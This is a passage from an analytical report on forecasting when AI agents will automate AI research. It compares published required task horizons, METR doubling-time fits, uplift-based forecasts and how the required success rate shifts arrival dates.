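The head knows the group's models and code, so the forecaster has to convert the 48 hours into the time a newcomer would need. The multiplier could be close to 1 if newcomers need only a fixed time to settle in, or 5 or more if METR's small comparison applies to long tasks. A reasonable choice is 2.5, with an 80% range from 1.25 to 5, which gives a central estimate of 120 hours.

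The head's estimate could also be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, if it is as accurate as METR's estimates. Assuming that this error and the error in the multiplier are independent, and that both are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, they combine as follows:

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 4)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 4.7$$

The 80% range for the required horizon is therefore 120 ÷ 4.7 to 120 × 4.7, or about 25 to 565 hours. Agents with a 40-hour horizon have passed the low end and are 3.8 doublings short of the high end. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the head's estimate. Even if the multiplier were known to be exactly 2.5, the range would still be 30 to 480 hours.

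Timing people would narrow the range considerably. If four contractors new to the group completed a close substitute and averaged 120 hours, the range would shrink to between 73 and 198 hours, and the multiplier would no longer be needed. The required horizon would then be between 0.9 and 2.3 doublings beyond 40 hours. Timing the contractors would take 480 hours of paid work, and perhaps twice as much if half of them failed, as they did on METR's longer tasks.

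## Published horizon requirements for automating AI research

The head of a research group can estimate how long it takes to plan one project, but AI research consists of thousands of projects. To date its automation, forecasters therefore usually name a single horizon at which they expect agents to manage all of the work, or at least all of the coding. The main published figures range from about 250 to 20,000 hours, a difference of 6.3 doublings, or more than three years at METR's long-run rate.

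### The figures behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research for the *AI 2027* scenario, gives both ends of this range. Its milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research that a company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. Coding includes setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so the milestone covers less than METR's AI R&D automation precursor.

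Both forecasters required an 80% success rate, partly because METR reports 80% horizons. Nikola Jurkovic put the required horizon at 1.5 work-months, or about 250 hours, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. Jurkovic argued that AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of the research process with a little input from colleagues. The low end reflects the 90-minute horizon of METR's contractors. Jurkovic took that figure to suggest that an AI with a short horizon might beat people at many coding tasks. This is weak support, because the contractors' figure is probably artificially low.

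Eli Lifland estimated that an AI should be able to automate large coding projects if it can fairly consistently do real tasks that take an AI company's best engineers six months. Lifland considered a horizon of less than a week very unlikely to be enough. Converting the six months to METR's scale gave ten work-years, or 20,000 hours. The increase is twentyfold because METR's contractors are slower than a company's best engineers and METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback on whether the work is going well.

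Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes the upper end to Lifland's uncertainty about how well METR's tests represent real work. Lifland thought an agent might need a 1,200-year horizon on those tests before it could do a few months of work at a real company. Without the conversion to METR's scale, Lifland's figure would be only two doublings above Jurkovic's.

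The two forecasters also tried a second method, which allows for the gap between benchmark and real work in months of progress instead of extra task length. It starts when agents match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's eight-hour machine learning problems. The forecasters then estimated how long each further difficulty would take to overcome at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates:

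| Difficulty to overcome | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
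| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected agents to reach month-long tasks soonest, but it added a total of about 62 months for everything after that, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. Its median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, while Lifland's was 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027. Most of this disagreement is about how much harder real work is than a clean task of the same length.

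The list of difficulties may also be incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply is that this history is a warning, but that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding.

Lifland and Jurkovic have since corrected the forecast twice, without changing the required horizon. In May 2025, Lifland moved the horizon-based method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly to better account for diminishing returns in software research. In December 2025, they reported that a coding error in the second method had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone, and that this had moved the median by about nine months.

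### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the forecast in *AI 2027* and put full automation of coding three to five years later than that forecast had. A significant reason was that the project now expected less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated.

The new milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It drops the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 copies per engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, at first put the required 80% horizon at three work-years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that he had cut it to one work-year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

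Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The lower requirement explains only part of Kokotajlo's change. Cutting it from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time. He had also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

The table compares the four requirements. It assumes that the best agents now have an 80% horizon of eight hours, a fifth of their 50% horizon of 40 hours.

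| Forecaster | Milestone | Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 8 hours | Median date given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 250 hours | 5.0 | 2027 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 20,000 hours | 11.3 | August 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated Coder | 6,000 hours | 9.6 | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 2,000 hours | 8.0 | Mid-2028 |

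Kokotajlo changed the requirement by a factor of three after seeing one new model. Nobody derived any of these figures from a list of the projects that AI companies carry out. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, where it wrote that people usually guessed some number of months when it asked them what horizon would match human coders, and that "nobody really knows".

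### The longest project or enough general skill

The estimates differ partly over what the horizon has to cover. Lifland's six months is meant to represent very difficult coding projects, so an agent with that horizon could take on the field's longest piece of work by itself. Jurkovic's figure, like METR's one-month landmark, assumes that an agent with enough general skill could handle a longer project in stages.

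Requiring a six-month horizon instead of a one-month horizon adds 2.6 doublings, or 16 to 18 months at METR's long-run rate. Which requirement is right depends on how well agents can split up research. FutureSearch argues in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that even one well-defined project, such as making a piece of code run faster, requires someone to choose the first approach, divide the work across a team of agents and combine the results into a final answer. The one-month requirement is reasonable only if agents can do this planning and assembly within a month.

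### Whether later doublings get easier

Lifland's required horizon was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet both got a median date in 2027 from the horizon-based method. One reason is that both gave a large probability (45% and 40%, respectively) to each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the one before.

AI Futures Project bases the argument on how people handle long projects. People break the work into stages, keep track of what they have done, regroup when something fails and learn new skills when they need them. They use the same abilities for a two-year project as for a one-year project, and an agent that has these abilities can apply them to a project of almost any length. Extending the horizon from one second to one day should therefore take more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times.

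In their simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic represented this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the previous one. Their starting point was the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Leaving out their other adjustments, this gives:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
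|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length at all | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, the 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon shifts the arrival date by 28 months. If doubling times shrink, it shifts the date by less than eight months, and agents would reach an unlimited horizon before the end of 2028. A forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of the required horizon only if they reject the argument that doubling times will shrink.

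The argument has a gap, because a longer task can be harder even if it needs no new skills. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, an assumption that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. To have an even chance of completing a work-month, the agent must average no more than one fatal mistake every 241 hours. For a work-year, the limit is one every 2,885 hours. The required error rate is twelve times lower for the year-long task, and it halves with every doubling of the horizon.

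Later doublings would be easier if agents also became better at noticing and repairing mistakes. People make many mistakes during year-long projects and still complete them. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the comparison with people may not hold, because AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Later doublings could also take longer if each longer horizon requires practice at that length, because a developer can have a model practise short coding problems a billion times, but not founding a company.

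The available measurements do little to support the argument. If it held for the tasks METR already uses, difficulty should rise more slowly with length among the longest ones. Nguyen and Fithian found no such slowing above 30 minutes. But their tasks are at most 30 hours long and the argument is mainly about months and years, so the result doesn't refute it. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, as expected if the argument is right, but developers also began training models to work as agents around then, which may have given a one-time boost.

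Better evidence may come from long tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that agents can often complete very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to verify and the work needs no new ideas. This suggests that length alone is a smaller obstacle than METR's chart implies. But Redwood puts the horizon for a 90% success rate on such jobs at hours or days instead of months, so agents cannot yet complete the longer ones reliably.

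Until someone tests agents on many tasks that take people months, a forecaster should calculate the date both with and without assuming that each doubling of the task horizon is easier than the last. In the AI Futures Model, changing only how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

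### Forecasting the automated share instead

This sensitivity is why Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who built the simpler model, left task horizons out of it. Kwa thinks the horizon is too poorly defined to settle whether later doublings get easier. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log E - \log E_{\text{half}})\big), \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

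Here *f* is the automated share and *σ* is the same S-shaped function METR uses to fit horizons. *E* is effective compute, the computing power behind the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. When *E* reaches *E*<sub>half</sub>, AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly further progress automates the rest.

The speed-up formula assumes that automated tasks take almost no time and that people still do all the others. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does half the tasks, and ten times as fast if it does 90%. METR put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026. The median date for the share to reach 99% is in 2032.

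METR's threshold for AI R&D automation is a more than tenfold speed-up, which in this model requires an automated share of only a little over 90%. With the middle of Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. In January 2026 it was growing about 13-fold a year, fivefold from algorithms and 2.6-fold from computing power. By a rough calculation, if that rate stayed constant, the share would reach 90% in early 2029 and 99% in late 2031, almost three years later.

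Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay the date. In the model, agents never automate all of the work, and AI that is better than people at choosing research directions provides no extra boost. But the inputs are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and its write-up. The date is most sensitive to *v* and to how quickly improvements in algorithms become harder to find. Kwa suggests that one way to estimate *v* is to guess how long research tasks are and use agents' horizons after all.

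### How much of the work is in long tasks

Tadepalli takes this approach and calculates the share of work-hours in tasks longer than a given length. The study uses 96 tasks from TH1.1 that people completed under timed conditions. Half of them take less than about 25 minutes, and three-quarters take less than 1.3 hours. Yet tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the total hours, because one eight-hour task involves as much work as 48 ten-minute ones.

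Above four hours, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which the remaining share falls by the same factor with every doubling of length:

$$\text{share of hours in tasks longer than } T = 0.74 \times \left(\frac{T}{4\text{ hours}}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = 1.31$$

With this value of *k*, each doubling of the agents' horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The tail never ends, so no horizon covers every task, but the uncovered share soon becomes small. A forecaster can therefore derive a required horizon instead of guessing it, by deciding what share of research hours agents have to cover and solving for *T*.

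The answer depends heavily on *k*, which Tadepalli estimates from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives 0.52, which means a much longer tail. Real issues that experienced open-source developers worked on give 1.87, but those developers had been asked to choose issues of at most two hours. Keeping the 74% fixed, the required horizons are:

| Value of *k* | Horizon that covers 90% of hours | Horizon that covers 99% of hours |
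|---|---|---|
| 1.87 | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| 1.31 | 18 hours | 107 hours |
| 0.52 | 188 hours | 15,700 hours |

The range for 99% is even wider than the gap between Jurkovic and Lifland. None of the 96 tasks takes longer than 18.5 hours, so every larger figure in the table is an extrapolation.

The central estimate also conflicts with current experience. With *k* at 1.31, a 40-hour horizon covers 96% of research hours, which would make research about 28 times as fast by Kwa's formula. Even the lowest *k* implies a 4.5-fold speed-up. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at AI companies only about twice as fast.

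METR designed its tasks as a test set, and they do not represent how researchers at an AI company spend their time. The calculation also treats an agent with a 40-hour horizon as able to do every shorter task, although a 50% horizon means it often fails. Tadepalli uses the distribution only to estimate how quickly the human share shrinks. This avoids some of the problem, but the estimate still depends on *k*. Anthropic has better data. It sorted its own research work into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but has published only the totals.

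Even agents with a long enough task horizon might not set off an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli calculates that software progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and computers only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and also gets cheaper to run quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and the speed at which running costs fell was the tighter limit in 80%. A company could therefore have agents able to do nearly all of its research but too little computing power to run enough of them.

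### The move to measured speed-up

The AI Futures Project now puts less weight on required horizons too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says it is unclear what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The update keeps the horizon-based forecast as one of three but gives the most weight to the one based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The third forecast uses AI companies' revenue.

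The simplest version of the uplift forecast extrapolates the uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028.

This threshold is much less uncertain than a required horizon. In the group's full model, the required uplift is 32, which would delay the milestone by less than four months. Much of the uncertainty is now in the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of who took part, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would put the milestone 33 months away, and starting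 from 4 would put it 13 months away.

Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and horizon forecasts gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent forecasts would provide, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that existing views may have influenced its choices.

The latest revision, from November 2026, also starts from measured speed-up. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

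A forecaster who still wants a required horizon for AI research can reasonably use one work-year at 80% success, the most recent published figure, with a range from one work-month to ten work-years. The range is wide enough that the assumed doubling time, and whether it stays constant, will affect the forecast date at least as much as the choice of one work-year.

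## Reading an arrival date off the doubling trend

Once a forecaster has a required horizon, such as one work-year for automating AI research, the arrival date takes one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{months to arrival} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

*D* is the doubling time in months. Both horizons must have the same success rate, here 50%. The best agents had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. A work-month is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings away, and a work-year is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months (the rate in METR's November 2026 update) and seven months (METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025).

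| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months (July 2027) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 14 months (February 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the required task length, a tenfold error in that length, or 3.3 doublings, moves the date by only 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the arrival of a work-year horizon by 19 months. At the faster rate, the estimate of the required length would have to be 40 times too low to cause the same delay.

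Faisal takes the current horizon, a rounded figure, from the news site The Information. If the exact horizon were 30 or 60 hours, the dates in the top row would move by at most about two months.

### Which years to fit

METR's published doubling times differ mainly in how far back the fitted data goes. The last column shows how long agents' task horizon would take to grow from 40 hours to a work-year at each rate.

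| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 36 |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 31 |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | 10-fold | 20 |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | 16 |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold | 20 |

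METR rounds its doubling time of 196 days up to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The rounding moves the projected arrival of a one-work-year task horizon three months later.

A long fitting period includes more models, so one unusual measurement has less influence, but it also averages over very different ways of building AI. GPT-2 could only continue text, while developers now train models to use tools and work through long tasks. A short period avoids mixing the two but relies on very few models. Only 11 of the models METR measured on TH1.1 set a record when they came out. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year between 20 and 30 months away.

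The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two fits used mostly the same models. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5's was 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11% higher. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks.

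Estimates for a single year are even less stable. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR's fit for all models since 2024 gave 109 days on the same task set, shorter than either estimate. Strong models released in autumn 2025 probably account for much of the difference.

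Other researchers get similar answers from METR's data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software, found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. This confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence about the pace, because it uses the same METR horizons. Malo, Yu and Qiu call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast.

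### Where to start counting

METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, so the wait should also start from that date. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. If the model behind the 40-hour figure came out two months before METR's update, every date in the first table moves two months earlier.

METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes horizons only for models that are already public, and it skips some of those. In May 2026, the models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

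Extrapolating the chart therefore gives the date when the public can use a model with the required horizon, but the developer will have had that model earlier. This matters for AI R&D automation, which would begin inside the company. If a developer uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, the forecaster should subtract four months from the date. A scenario that starts with a public model needs no correction.

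If internal models lead public ones by a constant amount of time, the doubling time is unaffected. If developers began holding models back for longer, the public trend would slow even though progress inside the companies had not. A forecaster who sees the trend slow should check whether release delays have grown before concluding that progress has slowed.

Starting from the latest reading is also risky. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out only two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, that is one doubling every two months. But the rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 in November is one doubling about every five months, and over the whole year the horizon doubled about every four months. The 12-hour reading was probably too high, or the model was unusually strong. A forecaster can reduce this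 problem by starting from the fitted line, which averages over several models.

### Near the top of a task set

Readings become unreliable when agents can do most of the tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The longer tasks in TH1.1 helped at first, cutting the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times.

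Claude Opus 4.6 used up most of that improvement. By Cotra's count, the set has 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on a few tasks, and a few wrong time estimates or faulty scoring programs could have changed it a lot. The confidence interval is 3.6 doublings wide, so at 3.6 months per doubling its two ends give dates 13 months apart.

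On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The TH1.1 chart ends with that model, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Forecasters had no reliable public measurement of the best agents for the next six months, even though the horizon passed a full work-week during that time.

TH2 filled the gap, and Kinniment and colleagues found that growth was still exponential, with the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. Cotra had predicted in March that METR might struggle to write tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. The update's full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities.

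Changing the test also makes it harder to compare 2025 with 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1 in late 2025. Going from there to 40 hours in a year implies a doubling time of 4.1 months. But if the switch to TH2 raised horizons by 55%, as the switch to TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the true doubling time was 5.3 months. If TH2 is the harder test, the true doubling time was shorter than 4.1 months. Testing the same models on both task sets would show how much the switch changed their measured horizons.

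### The shape of the curve

The date formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one takes a fixed fraction *r* less time than the one before, the wait for *n* doublings becomes:

$$\text{months to arrival} = D \times \frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}$$

A negative *r* means that growth is slowing. The table starts from 40 hours and a first doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Required horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
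|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Work-year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Ten work-years | 22 months | 32 months | 49 months |

The shape of the curve hardly changes the arrival date for tasks that take a work-month, but it moves the date for tasks that take ten work-years by more than two years. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in extrapolations of two or three doublings than in those of nine.

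METR uses a constant doubling time because an exponential curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. It rejected this because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of it. The good exponential fit therefore shows only that agents were not yet close to a ceiling, and one may still exist.

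METR made this comparison before most of the recent fast growth. Since then, fits to data from later start dates have given shorter doubling times, falling from 196 days to 131 to 89. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single change in pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. If there was a single change in pace then, growth was exponential both before and after it, but at a higher rate afterwards.

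The November 2026 figure fits the single change better. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the roughly three doublings since late 2025 should have cut the doubling time from 89 days to about 65, but METR's update gives 110 days. This evidence is weak because the two figures come from different task sets, but it doesn't support assuming that doublings are already getting shorter.

Doubling times could still get shorter later. Cotra argues that longer projects are easier to divide, so agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Even so, the required horizon would fall from six months to two. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, which would bring the arrival date forward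 by almost six months at the recent rate.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

A steady doubling time also depends on how quickly difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for agents than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Fitting difficulty as a curve most affects models with horizons of two to fifteen minutes, and moves some of their horizons outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

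The easy stretch does not seem to explain the trend's speed. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to track a fairly steady rise in ability, however the easy stretch affects the conversion of ability into hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

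Growth has also been fast above thirty minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on TH1.1. Over the next 21 months, horizons grew to 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. The recent pace would therefore look much the same without the easy tasks below thirty minutes.

The greater risk comes from longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect them to follow the same line, and that difficulty could flatten or steepen again. Suppose there is another flat stretch between 40 and 2,000 hours, as wide as the one between two and thirty minutes, so that it covers 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings. If agents crossed it almost at once, they would reach a work-year in about six months instead of 20. If difficulty instead rose twice as fast as usual over that stretch, they would need 34 months. Nobody can tell from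 tasks of up to 30 hours which is closer to the truth, and a straight-line fit would not reveal the bend even after agents had reached it.

### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Because METR has now published a horizon for November 2026, a forecaster can check what its earlier rates would have predicted for that month:

| Rate | Starting point | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
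| 7 months (March 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 196 days (January 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 19 hours |
| 131 days (January 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 37 hours |
| 89 days (January 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 92 hours |

The reported figure was about 40 hours, and the fit since 2023 came closest to it. After only 21 months, the prediction from the original seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of five, or 2.4 doublings. The prediction from the fit since 2024 was too high by a factor of more than two. This is a single test, and the change of task set could have made any of these predictions look more or less accurate, but the result counts against relying on either the longest or the shortest fitting period.

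Some of Cotra's forecasts were too high and others too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. After Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

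The original median was too low, since agents had already reached the 80th percentile by November. But the revision looks too high. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent rate. When METR published its update, less than six weeks of the year remained. The starting point is a likely cause, since a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches about 100 hours by November. The revision may still prove right for the kind of task Cotra had in mind, because TH2 includes more open-ended work than the task set the forecast covered.

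Some forecasters had expected a jump even earlier. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025 as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. When METR measured it again on TH1.1, its horizon was 3 hours and 34 minutes, which reduced the shortfall in doublings by about a third. The first measurement above eight hours came six months after GPT-5's release, with Claude Opus 4.6.

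### Whether the recent pace will last

The main reason to expect the pace to last or increase is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. The strongest evidence is METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

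If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the doubling time should keep shrinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. In that case, every arrival date calculated from a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would be too late.

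Horizons don't show this acceleration yet. If the doubling time since 2024 was 89 to 109 days and progress then became twice as fast, horizons should now double about every 50 days. The reported doubling time is 110 days, and growth from Claude Opus 4.5 to November's 40 hours was slightly slower than that. METR assessed one company and used a broader index of capability, so both findings can be right. But until horizons speed up too, a forecaster should not halve the 3.6-month doubling time to account for AI's help with research, because the figure already includes part of that help.

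Computing power may also become a limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that such a shortage stops acceleration early on. A shortage could still come later, when many more AI researchers are competing to run experiments on the same chips. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, in which case better research could not replace more hardware. Davidson still expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before METR's assessment. His doubts are mostly about whether progress would keep accelerating after that point.

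Part of the speed-up may also have been a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds some support for this in OpenAI figures. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on tasks from inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is short, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time will give dates that are too early for scenarios that depend on such work.

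For tasks like METR's, four months is a reasonable central doubling time. It is close to the doubling time seen since early 2025 and lies between the two fits that bracketed the November result. A range of three to seven months covers both a return to the fastest measured growth and a slowdown to the long-run rate, but not the compounding that Cotra describes. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, agents' task horizon would reach a work-month in July 2027 (range May 2027 to February 2028) and a work-year in October 2028 (range April 2028 to March 2030).

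## How the required success rate moves the date

The arrival dates above for a work-month and a work-year assume a 50% success rate, but no catastrophe scenario calls for exactly that rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly. Near 50%, an agent both succeeds and fails on many tasks, so a few faulty tasks hardly change the result, whereas an estimate near 99% depends on a small number of failures.

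A forecaster therefore has to set the success rate separately, by asking what happens in the scenario when the AI fails.

### Retries and detection

If an agent can fail without consequences and try again, a low success rate may be enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two measures for repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Pass@k is the relevant measure here. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in seven attempts.

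In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so even unlimited retries would raise the share it solves only from about half to about two-thirds, unless it would have solved some of the remaining third with more attempts than METR made. To benefit from retries, the agent also needs a way to tell which attempt worked.

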